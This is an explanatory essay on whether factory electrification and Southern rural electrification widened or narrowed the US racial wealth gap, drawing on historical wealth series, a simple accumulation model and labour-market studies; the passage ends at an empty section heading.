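# Did past general-purpose technologies widen or narrow racial wealth gaps?

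## The racial wealth gap since 1860 and how a technology can change it

The racial wealth gap in the United States is the difference between the wealth of white and Black Americans, meaning what they own minus what they owe. It is the largest economic gap between the two groups, and it has persisted for more than a century and a half since slavery ended. Over the same period, electric power, the internal combustion engine, the computer and the internet each spread through most of the American economy. Researchers have studied how these technologies affected the wages, jobs and movements of Black and white workers. Far less research measures their effects on wealth, so it is hard to say whether they widened or narrowed the gap. Many lists of general-purpose technologies now include artificial intelligence, and the earlier technologies are the closest thing to a precedent for how its gains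 might be divided.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term "general-purpose technology" into growth theory in a 1995 paper, and the usual short definition follows theirs. It requires that most of the economy use the technology, that the technology keep improving, and that it prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey list six characteristics in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. Among their additions are that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, that it starts out crude, and that some of the inventions it makes possible change social and political life as well as production. The test about substitutes answers an objection from the historian Alexander Field, who pointed out that a felt-tipped pen is general-purpose too. Field's other example was the cotton gin, which had one purpose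 and enormous consequences, and Bekar and colleagues agree that such machines exist.

The mechanical cotton picker, like the cotton gin, does one job in one crop. Its only general-purpose part is the engine that drives it. Electricity and computing are clearer examples of general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) calls electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important to date.

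Bekar and colleagues define general-purpose technologies by what they do in production, which leaves open who gains from them. They treat a surge in productivity as a possible result, not a requirement. In their account, a technology becomes general-purpose gradually. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, with no obvious moment of change in between, so any dates for "the spread of the computer" are partly a choice.

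Wealth is everything a household owns on a given day minus everything it owes, while income is what it receives over a year. Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wealth of Two Nations*, calculate that in 2019 Black Americans had about 50 cents of income for every dollar of white income, but only 17 cents of wealth for every dollar of white wealth. Income and wealth can also move in opposite directions. Between the 2022 and 2025 rounds of the Federal Reserve's household survey, Black families' average income fell (Federal Reserve, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*, 2026), while their average wealth rose (Urban Institute, *Nine Charts About Wealth Inequality in America*, 2026). So evidence that a technology raised Black wages does not by itself show how it affected the wealth gap.

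### From 56 to 1 to 6 to 1

The last US census to ask people what they owned was in 1870, and most modern surveys that record both wealth and race begin in the 1980s. Derenoncourt and colleagues combined different sources to cover the century in between, and how they joined those sources matters when comparing the resulting data with the history of a technology.

For 1860 and 1870 the economists used individual census returns, which list the value of each person's real estate and personal property. They counted the wealth of the 3.95 million people enslaved in 1860, 89 per cent of Black Americans, as zero. For 1880 to 1926 the national total comes mainly from a census report on taxable wealth. Black wealth comes from tax records in the six Southern states that tabulated property by race: Arkansas, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana, North Carolina and Virginia. The economists used those records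 to estimate a single growth rate of about 5.3 per cent a year, then projected the 1870 national Black total forward at that rate. For 1930 and 1936 they used Monroe Work's *Negro Year Book*, an annual survey of Black economic and social life, and rescaled its figures to fit the estimates on either side. From 1950 they used the Survey of Consumer Finances, the Federal Reserve's household survey, including its archived early waves. "White" wealth in the series is the wealth of everyone who is not Black, which makes almost no difference before 1970 and understates the ratio somewhat afterwards.

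Average white wealth per person was 56 times average Black wealth per person in 1860 and 23 times in 1870. The end of slaveholders' property in human beings accounts for only about 9 points of that 33-point fall in the ratio. Southern land prices also collapsed, and Black wealth per person tripled, from about $13 to $39. This white-to-Black wealth ratio then fell to about 11 in 1900, 10 around 1920, 9 in the 1930s and 7 in the 1950s. Since then it has stayed between 5 and 7. It has risen modestly since the 1980s and was about 6 in 2020. Derenoncourt and colleagues attribute that rise largely to white households' greater holdings of shares.

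Other evidence supports the early figures fairly well. The value of Black church property, which congregations paid for themselves, grew at 5.5 per cent a year over roughly the same decades, close to the rate from the tax records. The six states held 25 per cent of Black wealth in 1870 and 24 per cent in 1950, so Black wealth there grew about as fast as in the rest of the country. A 1913 study of Kansas City quotes national figures of $90 per Black person and $1,000 per white person, a ratio of 11.1, which is close to the series' 11.4 for 1900.

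So the level of the ratio is fairly secure, but the timing of its changes is less certain. The series uses one constant growth rate for Black wealth from 1870 to the late 1920s, so every short-term fluctuation in the ratio over those years comes from the national total. If electric motors had raised or lowered Black wealth in 1915, the change would not appear in the series. The main series also has no observations between 1936 and 1950, a period that covers much of the history of the tractor and of the arrival of electric lines on Southern farms. The figures before 1950 leave out debt, for lack of consistent records, which makes them less useful for studying farmers who bought land or machines on credit.

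### Why the ratio falls on its own

Derenoncourt and colleagues explain the path with a short equation, which they apply to each group separately. In simple form:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t(1+q) + sY_t$$

W is the group's average wealth, and q is its rate of capital gain, meaning the yearly rise in the price of things it already owns. Y is average income, and s is the share of income saved. (The published version also applies the gain to the year's new saving, which changes little.) Divide by W and wealth turns out to grow at the rate q + sY/W. The ratio therefore changes each year by approximately

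$$(q_w - q_b) + \left(\frac{s_wY_w}{W_w} - \frac{s_bY_b}{W_b}\right)$$

where w and b stand for white and Black. A difference in capital gains passes straight into the ratio, point for point. Saving works through the fraction Y/W, so a group with little wealth relative to its income gets a large percentage boost from quite ordinary thrift. In 1870 white wealth came to 6.6 years of white income and Black wealth to about one year of Black income. Saving 5 per cent of income thus added some 5 per cent a year to Black wealth, and less than 1 per cent to white wealth.

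In 1870, the white-to-Black ratio was 23 for wealth and 3.6 for income. If both groups then saved 5 per cent of their income for thirty years, with fixed incomes and no capital gains, the wealth ratio would still halve to about 11.

The equal-conditions benchmark in *Wealth of Two Nations* starts both groups in 1870 with their actual wealth and income. Both then save 5 per cent of their income and receive capital gains of 1 per cent a year, while their incomes grow at the long-run rates found in the data, 2.3 per cent a year for Black Americans and 2 per cent for white Americans. Under these conditions, the white-to-Black wealth ratio is 3 in 2020 and still 1.4 in 2200, when incomes in the model are equal. The starting wealth gap was so large that even if the income gap had shrunk to its present size immediately in 1870, the wealth ratio would now be 1.8.

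Since the actual ratio is about 6, conditions were evidently not equal. The model best fits the actual path when the Black saving rate is 1.3 percentage points below the white rate and the Black rate of capital gain is 0.2 points below the white rate, on average over 150 years. Exclusion from banks, land sales and housing markets would produce differences like these, as would low income itself, and the fit doesn't show how much each contributed.

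The benchmark takes income growth as given, so it already includes whatever motors, tractors and computers did to incomes. The frozen-income calculation comes closer to showing America without new technology, and there the ratio falls fast. A fall in the ratio while a technology spread is therefore weak evidence that the technology helped. Comparing how fast the ratio and the benchmark fell over the same years is more informative.

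| Period | Ratio in the data, per year | Ratio under equal conditions, per year | Technologies then spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1900 | fell a little under 2.5% | fell nearly 3% | steam power, railways |
| 1900–1930 | fell 0.3% | fell 1.4% | electric motors in factories |
| 1930–1960 | fell about 1% | fell about 1% | rural electricity, tractors, the cotton picker |
| 1960–1980 | fell about 1.5% | fell more slowly | the last of the cotton picker, early computers |
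| 1980–2020 | rose slightly | kept falling | computers, the internet |

The rates come from Derenoncourt and colleagues. Their 0.3 per cent for 1900 to 1930 looks low, because their own figures for the start and end of that period, 11.4 and 9.1, imply about 0.75 per cent. Either rate is well below 1.4 per cent.

Every row has a rival explanation, so the last column alone can't show whether a technology widened or narrowed the gap. Southern states tightened Jim Crow, the body of law that enforced segregation, in the decades when factories electrified. The Civil Rights Act and wider minimum-wage coverage came in the 1960s. A national series with a handful of observations per generation can't be used to separate the effects of these laws from those of the technologies. Separating them requires comparing places or workers that got a technology early with others that got it late or not at all.

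### One year, several answers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the equation and shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Average white wealth is 600 and average Black wealth is 100, with incomes of 100 and 50. Both groups save 5 per cent of income, which is 5 for white savers and 2.5 for Black savers.

| After one year | White wealth | Black wealth | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
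| Starting point | 600 | 100 | 6.00 | 500 |
| Saving only, no capital gains | 605 | 102.5 | 5.90 | 502.5 |
| Gains of 5% for both groups | 635 | 107.5 | 5.91 | 527.5 |
| Gains of 5% (white) and 3% (Black) | 635 | 105.5 | 6.02 | 529.5 |
| No gains, Black income 60 instead of 50 | 605 | 103 | 5.87 | 502 |

With saving alone, the ratio falls to 5.90 while the absolute gap grows from 500 to 502.5, so "convergence" and "a widening gap" both correctly describe that year. An equal capital gain of 5 per cent for everybody hardly changes the ratio but adds more than 27 to the gap, because 5 per cent of 600 is much more than 5 per cent of 100. If the wealthier group gains 5 per cent and the other 3 per cent, the ratio rises as well. In this example, the ratio falls only if the two rates of gain differ by less than 1.67 percentage points, because a larger difference outweighs the effect of saving.

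The two measures also differ in real data. The Urban Institute puts the difference between average white and average Black family wealth at about $350,000 in 1983 and more than $1.3 million in 2025. By this measure, the gap widened greatly during the computer age. The ratio of the averages has risen far less since the 1980s. In 2025 it was about 7, with average white wealth at $1.7 million and average Black wealth at $242,500.

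Averages can also misrepresent the typical household's wealth, because a few very large fortunes can raise the mean without changing the median, the wealth of the household in the middle. In *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (2026), Drew DeSilver of the Pew Research Center collects the medians back to 1989. In 2025, the median was $332,100 for white households and $36,800 for Black households, a ratio of 9, up from 6.4 three years earlier. Average Black wealth rose over those three years, so wealth must have become more unequal among Black families too. A technology that enriches a few Black investors and does nothing for anyone else will narrow the gap in means but leave the gap in medians unchanged.

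The starting year also affects whether the median gap appears to have narrowed or widened as computers and the internet spread. It halved if measured from 1989 but grew if measured from 1992. DeSilver's figures put the white-to-Black ratio of median wealth at nearly 18 in 1989 and about 7 in 1992. The Black median more than doubled between those two surveys, probably as much because of chance differences in the samples as because of economic change, so conclusions that depend on the 1989 figure are weak.

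The ratio also varies by source. The Census Bureau's *Households With a White, Non-Hispanic Householder Were Ten Times Wealthier* (2024) reports a ratio of ten for 2021, using a different federal survey. The think tank Demos estimates that white households hold roughly 21 times the wealth of Black households, but it compares each group's total wealth, and there are many more white households. By the same method, the estimates of Derenoncourt and colleagues would give non-Black Americans 39 times as much wealth as Black Americans, who make up 12.4 per cent of the population and own 2.5 per cent of the wealth. Per person, the same shares give a ratio of 5.5.

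Only the ratio of averages goes back to 1860, so long-run comparisons have to rely on it. It also does not grow merely because the whole country gets richer. The median better reflects the wealth of ordinary households, but its series starts only in 1950. The absolute gap also matters because households need dollars to pay for houses, tuition and retirement.

The record for other groups is shorter. Derenoncourt and colleagues find that the white-to-Hispanic wealth ratio has stayed near 6 since 1980, rising slightly. Immigration complicates the comparison, because the ratio is more than twice as high for Hispanic immigrants as for Hispanic Americans born in the country. The 2025 averages in the Urban Institute's charts are $334,800 for Hispanic families and $2.2 million for Asian families, the latter about 1.3 times the white average. The survey has reported Asian families separately only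 since 2022, and their average combines communities with very different levels of wealth.

### Ownership, credit and jobs

A technology can change the wealth ratio only by changing W, q, s or Y more for one group than for the other, because the accumulation equation has no separate term for technology. It can do this in three main ways.

Ownership is the most direct way a technology can change the gap. A new technology makes some existing things more valuable, such as shares in the firms that exploit it or houses along a new power line, and whoever already owns them makes a capital gain on their whole holding. The technology can also strip a group of property, as when machinery favours large farms and small owners have to sell at low prices. If the Black wealth of 100 in the example falls by 10, the ratio stands at 6.54 after a year of saving, and no likely change in wages could undo that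 within the year.

Credit access, meaning whether a person can borrow, how much and at what interest rate, helps determine who can become an owner. For example, two farmers each have 100. One borrows another 100 at 4 per cent and buys land worth 200, while the other is refused a loan and buys land worth 100. If land rises by 10 per cent over the year, the borrower has 116 after repaying the loan and the other farmer has 110. If it falls by 10 per cent, they have 76 and 90. Credit therefore magnifies the gains and losses when a technology changes prices, and it may be the only way for someone with few savings to buy the machine. Access is still very unequal. InvestmentNews' *Fed survey reveals cracks beneath stable surface of US financial health* reports that in a Federal Reserve survey, 54 per cent of Black applicants in 2025 were refused credit or offered less than they had asked for, more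 than double the white rate. That comparison does not adjust for income or credit history, so it does not show how much of the gap is due to discrimination.

Technology affects the wealth gap through jobs because of occupational sorting, the uneven spread of racial groups across kinds of work, whatever the cause. A machine that replaces field hands and raises mechanics' pay will change the average incomes of two groups if one of them supplies most of the field hands, even if employers treat everyone the same when it arrives. Most research on technology and race is about this route, which is the slowest of the three. In the table above, a rise of a fifth in Black incomes moved the wealth ratio from 5.90 to 5.87. The effect builds up if the higher income lasts. After thirty years of saving without capital gains, the ratio would be 3.95 with the higher income and 4.29 without it. Displacement,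 the loss of a job or a tenancy to a machine, can work faster, because a family with no wages has to live on its savings, and its saving rate turns negative.

One technology can work through all of these at once, and in opposite directions. Suppose it raises Black incomes by a fifth and in the same year brings gains of 5 per cent on white wealth and 3 per cent on Black wealth. The white-to-Black wealth ratio ends the year at 5.99, almost exactly where it began, even though wage data alone would suggest great progress.

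## Electric motors in factories, 1900 to 1940

Electric motors replaced steam engines as the main source of power in American factories within about thirty years. Benetti (2026), in *The Social Consequences of Technological Change*, puts their share of manufacturing horsepower at under 5 per cent in 1899, 23 per cent in 1909 and 77 per cent in 1929. Most farms did not get electric motors until the 1930s or later. More than half of Black men worked on farms in 1900, compared with about a third of white men, according to census figures compiled by the economic historian Thomas Maloney. Most Black workers were therefore in jobs that did not use electric motors when factories began to install them.

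In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the engine, because the shafts and belts wasted energy over distance. Gangs of labourers carried materials between machines. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that a product moved through the building in one direction. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, while handling materials took over 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill. The new layout therefore probably saved more money than the cheaper power.

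Electrification also changed factory jobs. Under steam, machine operators often maintained their machines as well as running them. After electrification, they stayed at a fixed station and repeated a narrower task that a newcomer could learn quickly. Factories needed more of these semi-skilled operatives, and more clerks and managers, but fewer people to fetch and carry. In 1900, 25.5 per cent of Black men and 14 per cent of white men were labourers outside farming, while 7.3 per cent of Black men and 13.4 per cent of white men were operatives. Electrification therefore reduced factories' demand for a kind of work that Black men were especially likely to do, while adding jobs they could have moved into without a long apprenticeship.

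### Jobs and pay

Power companies tended to build lines where they expected demand, so comparing counties that had lines with counties that didn't would be misleading. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, used geography to avoid this problem. Steep, fast rivers can produce cheap electricity, but usually in remote places, and before about 1920 little of it could be sent far. High-voltage lines made it possible to send more power over long distances, and counties near good dam sites got more of these lines for reasons that had little to do with their workers. The economists measured the hydroelectric potential within 50 miles of each county's centre and used it to isolate the grid growth that came from being near such sites.

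By one estimate, an extra 100 kilometres of power line raised the share of working men employed as operatives by 0.86 percentage points and lowered the share who were farmers by 0.72 points. Scaled up to the grid's full growth between 1910 and 1940, the effect is a 3.5-point rise in operatives, over half of the national increase, and a 2.9-point fall in farmers, about a quarter of the national decline. The effect came from rural counties, and the most densely populated counties showed no clear change. Counties with the best dam sites were already more industrial in 1910, though the estimates adjust for that. The scaled-up figures are less certain because they assume that few people moved between counties. This is especially doubtful for Black workers, since the share of Black Americans living in the South fell from 89 to 77 per cent over the same period.

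Damron followed 714 North Carolina cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, using yearly returns that the state's labour department published for individual factories. When a mill electrified, its output per worker rose by about 10 per cent relative to mills that did not. The wages of its best-paid men rose by about 4.5 per cent and those of its best-paid women by about 3.5 per cent, but its lowest wages did not change.

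In the state's other industries, electrified factories paid about 16 per cent more on average and produced over 30 per cent more per worker. Their labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, was about 4 per cent lower because output rose further than pay. Damron measures this share as a factory's wages divided by the value of its output. Some of these differences may exist because better-run factories electrified first. Among 1,140 factories that Damron traced from 1915 to 1920, the gains were smaller and the fall in the labour share was no longer statistically significant.

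Atack, Margo and Rhode (2025), in *Wage Inequality in American Manufacturing, 1820–1940*, seem at first to contradict the cotton mill results. They compared the weekly pay of production workers in about 40 Massachusetts industries in 1895 and 1920. The ratio of median pay to pay at the 10th percentile fell by about 17 per cent on average, and it tended to fall furthest where electric horsepower per worker rose most. They estimate that electrification accounts for 80 per cent of the fall, because it eliminated low-paid jobs such as shovelling coal and carrying materials. The estimate relies on data from one state in two years, and the First World War had disrupted wages shortly before the second.

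An invented factory with 100 workers shows how both findings can be right.

| | Steam | Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Labourers, at $6 a week | 20 | 5 |
| Operatives, at $10 a week | 60 | 75 |
| Mechanics | 20, at $15 a week | 20, at $16 a week |
| Highest wage divided by lowest | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| Middle worker's pay divided by pay a tenth of the way up | 1.67 | 1.00 |

The wage gap between mechanics and labourers has widened, as in the cotton mills. But there are now so few labourers that the worker at the 10th percentile of wages is an operative, so inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution has fallen, as in Massachusetts.

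The table would look the same whether the factory promoted its fifteen surplus labourers or dismissed them and hired fifteen other people as operatives. If the dismissed labourers were Black and the new operatives were white, pay inside the factory became more equal while Black incomes fell. The results from Gaggl and colleagues, Damron, and Atack and colleagues all combine workers of different races. Any gain for Black workers can only be inferred from these results, and it depends on who held the jobs afterwards.

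### Who got the new jobs

Benetti used maps of the grid and complete census returns from 1900 to 1940 to measure how electrification changed the makeup of each industry's workforce. Benetti counted a county as electrified once it was within 50 kilometres of a large power station or about 5 kilometres of a high-voltage line, and compared the same industry in counties that had power and counties that did not yet have it. Electrification raised the immigrant share of an industry's workers by 1.61 percentage points and lowered the share of US-born white workers by the same amount. It had no detectable effect on the Black share.

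Electrified industries also employed more people, so a constant share would mean more Black factory workers, but no gain relative to other groups. Benetti also found no change in the groups' relative standing by occupation. That measure is based on each occupation's median income in 1950, so it misses pay differences within the same job.

Benetti attributes immigrants' gains to the fact that work in electric factories required less talking. In steam-powered factories, foremen often formed gangs from a single nationality so that the men could understand one another. A shared language mattered less at a fixed workstation, and the largest gains went to immigrants from Southern and Eastern Europe and from non-English-speaking countries. If this explanation is right, electric motors lowered a language barrier that had not been keeping Black Americans out, since they already spoke English.

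Benetti left out the largest cities of 1900 because they had local power before the maps begin. Aeppli (2025), in *Employment Opportunity, Racial Inequality, and Industrial Modernization in the Early Twentieth Century*, studied urban factories and found more opportunity for Black workers. In 1918 the US Housing Corporation, a wartime federal agency, asked manufacturers to count their workers by race. Aeppli digitised the replies from 1,137 plants in eleven cities and matched them with a credit agency's estimates of each firm's worth. Aeppli reasoned that firms with more capital divided work into simple tasks, and that more bureaucratic firms took hiring away from foremen, who tended to recruit through their own ethnic networks.

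In Atlanta, Cincinnati and Columbus, Black workers' share of the workforce was about 2 percentage points higher in a firm worth 2.7 times as much as another with the same number of employees. That is a large difference for Cincinnati, where Black workers made up 3.2 per cent of the surveyed workforce and four in five plants employed none. The number of employees made no such difference. The relationship between wealth and Black employment already existed in January 1914, though it was weaker, so the wartime labour shortage can't be the whole explanation. The evidence on bureaucracy is more limited, because Aeppli's only measure of it was whether a firm typed its reply. Firms that did so in Atlanta had a Black share about 10 percentage points higher, but there was no clear relationship in the two Ohio cities.

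Black men mostly held low-level jobs. In a sample of Cincinnati draft cards, 52 per cent of Black men were labourers, compared with 6 per cent of white men. Richer firms employed more labourers. White men earned $6.40 a week more than Black men in the Atlanta plants and $2.35 more in the Ohio ones. Almost all of the gap was between men in the same plant. In Ohio, average pay was slightly higher in the plants where Black men worked than in those where white men worked, but Black men held worse jobs.

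Aeppli's data don't record whether a plant used electricity. A richer firm probably had more machinery and motors, but it may also have had steadier orders or more reason to look for workers outside the unions.

Ford's Detroit plants were the most striking example of modern factories hiring Black workers. Damron quotes Henry Ford's view that "modern industry could not be carried on with the belt and line shaft". In 1940 the company employed half of the Black men in Detroit and 14 per cent of the white men. Maloney and Whatley (1995) found in *Making the Effort* that the difference arose because other employers excluded Black workers. A job at Ford was almost the only way for a young married Black man to earn enough to support a family, and to keep it he had to accept a pace of work that white married men tended to avoid.

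*Arbitraging a Discriminatory Labor Market* (Foote, Whatley and Wright, 2003) examined Ford's employee records from 1918 to 1947 and found virtually no difference in wages by race. Black workers also quit less often than white workers in similar conditions, so Ford could profit from other firms' discrimination without paying Black workers less. Other carmakers did pay Black workers less, according to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The same research estimates, using a model, that Ford's policy roughly halved the racial wage gap in south-east Michigan in 1947, because other employers had to compete for the same workers.

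Ford's rivals also had electric motors and assembly lines, yet they typically turned Black workers away. The technology made it practical to hire thousands of people with no factory experience, but employers decided whether any of those people were Black.

Cotton milling was North Carolina's largest industry, and Southern mills almost always reserved spinning and weaving for white workers. In 1915, South Carolina made it illegal for mills to let Black and white employees work in the same room. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of North Carolina's mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. The raises that Damron found for the best-paid mill workers must therefore have gone almost entirely to white families. This is an inference, because the wage figures separate men from women but not Black workers from white.

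The invented households in the previous section can illustrate how such exclusion affects wealth. Their white-to-Black wealth ratio fell from 6 to 4.29 over thirty years of saving. If electrification raises both groups' incomes by 16 per cent at the start, the ratio falls to 4.14 instead. If it raises only white incomes, the ratio falls only to 4.42, so convergence is slower even though no Black household becomes poorer.

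Unions restricted access to many of the better jobs in the North. Maloney reports that many unions had written rules against Black members, and that this began to change only in the mid-1930s. Employers responded by hiring Black workers to break strikes, which got some of them into the plants but worsened relations with white workers. Few were promoted. Aeppli cites an estimate that under 2 per cent of foremen in Chicago were Black.

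The First World War is the main rival explanation for the Black hiring that did take place. Before the war, Black Detroiters made up very little of the city's industrial workforce, as The Henry Ford's *African American Workers at Ford Motor Company* describes. Then military orders increased the demand for labour just as the war cut off immigration from Europe, and Northern employers began recruiting in the South. Factories were electrifying quickly in the same years. Benetti's method helps to separate the two causes because it compares counties in the same state and decade, which the war mostly affected in similar ways. Benetti finds no effect of electrification on the Black share, which suggests that the labour shortage did more than motors to bring Black workers into industry, at least outside the largest cities.

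### Who owned the factories and the power companies

If the labour share fell, as Damron's broader comparison suggests, owners received a larger part of what electrified factories produced. There is much less evidence on who owned these factories than on who worked in them. In 1900, according to Maloney, 6.9 per cent of white men and 0.8 per cent of Black men were proprietors, managers or officials. This census category is only a rough guide to factory ownership because it also includes shopkeepers and salaried managers.

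Electrification favoured firms that could raise money. In North Carolina, factories owned by corporations were much more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals or partners, and Damron finds that this was mainly because corporations had more capital invested. Black-owned workshops were likely to be small and unincorporated, so they were probably among the last to buy motors. According to Gaggl and colleagues, the early power supply in cities came mainly from private utilities and large manufacturers, with town-owned plants playing a smaller role.

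Much of the profit from factory electrification went to company shareholders and lenders. None of these sources gives the shareholders' race. Average Black wealth was about a tenth of average white wealth in these decades, so Black Americans could have owned only a small part of the companies. If they also held a smaller fraction of their wealth in shares than white Americans did, rising company profits would have increased the ratio of white to Black wealth.

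## Electric lines to Southern farms and homes, 1930s to 1950s

By 1930 almost every sizeable American town had electricity, but only about 10 per cent of farms did. The South was further behind. In the mid-1930s about 3 per cent of North Carolina's farms had power, according to NCpedia's *Electricity's Impact on Rural Life* (1985), and 1 per cent of Mississippi's did. Private power companies argued that farmers used too little electricity to pay for the long lines needed to reach them.

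Rural lines mattered more to Black Americans than to white Americans because a larger share of Black Americans lived on farms. In 1940, the share was 35 per cent among nonwhite Americans, nearly all of whom were Black, and 22 per cent among white Americans (Franklin 1952, *Housing of the Nonwhite Population 1940 to 1950*).

### Loans to cooperatives

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to lend money for these lines. Kitchens and Fishback (2013) describe the procedure in *Flip the Switch*. Farmers who wanted power marked on a county map where a line should run. They then formed a cooperative, a non-profit company owned by its customers, and found a supplier willing to sell it electricity wholesale. They also needed permission from landowners along the route, and often had no legal power to compel it. If the REA judged that electricity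 sales would cover the debt, it lent the cost of the line for 25 years at about 3 per cent interest, compared with the usual 6 per cent for such loans. Separate five-year loans helped pay for wiring houses.

A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line serving about 800 customers. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the low interest rate, compared with the usual rate on a farm mortgage, was worth about $43,000 on a loan of that size, or $54 per customer. Nearly all the borrowers paid on time. By the end of 1942 they had repaid 37 per cent of the loans in full and were ahead of schedule on another 53 per cent. In five years the programme connected more than 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number with electricity.

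A farmer who joined a cooperative risked only a $5 membership fee. The cooperative did the borrowing, so members did not need good credit or land as collateral. In principle, this made the programme far more open to poor farmers than a bank was, but tenants also needed their landlord's permission to wire the house. Cooperatives chose local directors, partly because they could track down absentee landowners. In the segregated South, this probably left white landowners in charge of most cooperatives, although Kitchens and Fishback do not record the race of members or directors.

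### Why landowners gained more than tenants

Kitchens and Fishback use a standard model of farm profits to show how the gains from a new line are divided. In simplified notation, a farm's yearly profit changes by

$$\Delta\pi = G - T\,\Delta r - L\,\Delta v - E\,\Delta p$$

A new electric line lowers the price of energy, which adds to farm profit. It also makes the land more productive, so more people want to farm there. Because the amount of land is fixed, they bid up the rent per acre.

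Tenants pay that higher rent to a landlord, while owners who farm their own land keep the money and also see their farms become worth more. Suppose that electricity lets a rented farm earn an extra $6 a year and that competition for land raises the rent by $5. The tenant keeps $1 a year and the landlord receives $5. A buyer who wants a 5 per cent return will now pay $100 more for the farm. A sharecropper, who is paid in a share of the crop, would do better than the tenant if the crop grew and the share stayed the same, but the $100 increase in the farm's value would still belong to the landlord.

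Kitchens and Fishback measured the loans' effects by comparing changes over the 1930s in 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people. They adjusted for other federal spending and for each county's distance from existing power lines, because the agency favoured places that were cheap to connect. The average loan made the value of output per farm about 5 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and accounted for more than half of the rise in the total value of crops in the counties that borrowed.

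The loans reduced landowners' losses during the Depression decade. Land and buildings in those counties lost about 16 per cent of their value per acre, and would have lost about 20 per cent without the loans. The loans were not correlated with how the same counties had changed in the 1920s, which makes it less likely that the agency chose places that were already doing better.

These county averages combine owners of all races. Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) gives census figures for who held which position on Southern farms in 1930.

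| Position | Black | White | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and managers | 183,000 | 1,250,000 | 13% |
| Tenants paying cash rent | 98,000 | 140,000 | 41% |
| Other tenants, except sharecroppers | 208,000 | 569,000 | 27% |
| Sharecroppers | 393,000 | 383,000 | 51% |
| Wage labourers | 511,000 | 603,000 | 46% |

About 42 per cent of the white people in the table were owners or managers, compared with 13 per cent of the Black people. The difference grew while the lines spread. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of white owners and managers in the South rose by 11 per cent and the number of nonwhite ones fell by 5 per cent, according to *An American Dilemma*.

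### Race in North Carolina's demand forecasts

In 1934, a year before the federal programme began, North Carolina carried out a survey to estimate how much electricity rural households would buy and where lines would pay for themselves. Planners adjusted their forecasts with a "correction factor", a table that graded groups from A to D. The adjustment depended partly on race.

Southern officials could build separate schools for Black and white children, but a power line passes everyone who lives along the road, and in sparsely populated areas planners might need all of them as customers. The correction factor let the planners count Black households as possible customers while still treating them differently from white ones.

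This kind of adjustment could determine whether a line was built. Later in the 1930s, a proposed line in the state had to earn 20 per cent of its construction cost in its first year to qualify for federal money. Lines cost roughly $1,000 a mile to build, so that meant about $200 in sales per mile. If a mile of road had three white farms and three Black farms, each likely to spend $36 a year, expected sales would be $216 and the line would qualify. If planners halved the forecast for the Black farms, expected sales would fall to $162 and none of the six farms would get power. A mile with six white farms would still qualify, so the lines would go to white districts first.

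Adjusting by race lowered the expected purchases of Black farmers who could afford a refrigerator as well as those who could not. A planner might have defended the adjustment on the ground that Black farmers were poorer and would buy less, but surveyors can ask farmers about their income directly.

Nobody knows how far the survey influenced where lines were built. NCpedia's *Rural Electrification* explains that the state's electrification authority, created in April 1935, could not order anyone to build a line and had to work with the existing power companies. The federal agency then applied its own tests to each application. In *Power for All?*, a dissertation on eastern North Carolina, the geographer Conor Harrison (2014) argues more broadly that control over the supply of electricity helped to shape racial inequalities that persist in the region. That could be true even if the 1934 forecasts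 had no effect on where lines were built.

### Wired farms with unwired houses

Electricity did not always reach everyone living on a connected farm. *Electricity on farms in the clay hills area of Mississippi* (Gaines and Davis, 1952) reports interviews conducted in the summer of 1950 on 500 electrified farms in 19 counties. Every farm operator's house had electricity, because the sample included only connected farms, but only 55 per cent of the houses of sharecroppers and labourers did. The survey counted tenants who ran their own farms as operators, and sharecroppers as labourers.

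The farmers gave four reasons for leaving the other houses unwired:

- Sharecroppers did not want to be responsible for the electricity bill.
- The houses were in such poor condition that they were not worth wiring.
- The houses stood empty for much of the time.
- The farmers were replacing sharecroppers with machines.

These explanations came from the people who ran the farms, not from the families in the unwired houses. Landlords were also largely responsible for the poor state of the houses. Myrdal reports that about half of Black farm homes in eleven Southern states had foundations in poor condition, and that white farm homes, though often bad, were better. A landlord who wired only the sound houses would have left out a larger share of Black families than of white families, even without considering race.

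Gaines and Davis divide the houses by tenure and not by race, but Southern figures for 1930 allow a rough estimate of the racial gap in electricity that tenure alone could have produced. About 65 per cent of Black farm workers were sharecroppers or wage labourers, compared with a third of white farm workers. If landlords on electrified farms wired 55 per cent of these workers' houses regardless of race, and everyone else on those farms had power, then about 71 per cent of the Black workers and 85 per cent of the white workers there would have had electricity at home. The true gap may have been quite different, because sharecropping in the clay hills had halved since 1930, some labourers lived with relatives who ran farms, and the estimate leaves out farms without a line.

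Connected households also differed in how much electricity they used. In 1949, farms run by their owners used 1,588 kilowatt-hours on average, compared with 897 for cash tenants and 724 for share tenants. All 179 electric water systems in the sample were on owner-operated farms. Owners had larger farms and higher incomes, which explains part of the difference. Tenants may also have had less reason to install pumps, since doing so would improve someone else's property.

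Fewer than a third of the farms had any electrical equipment for farm work, and even on the largest farms about 80 per cent of the electricity went to household use. Electricity in this part of Mississippi therefore probably improved home life more than farming. The effect on farm output may have been smaller than the average Kitchens and Fishback found, although a wired house would still have made a farm easier to sell.

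### What the censuses counted

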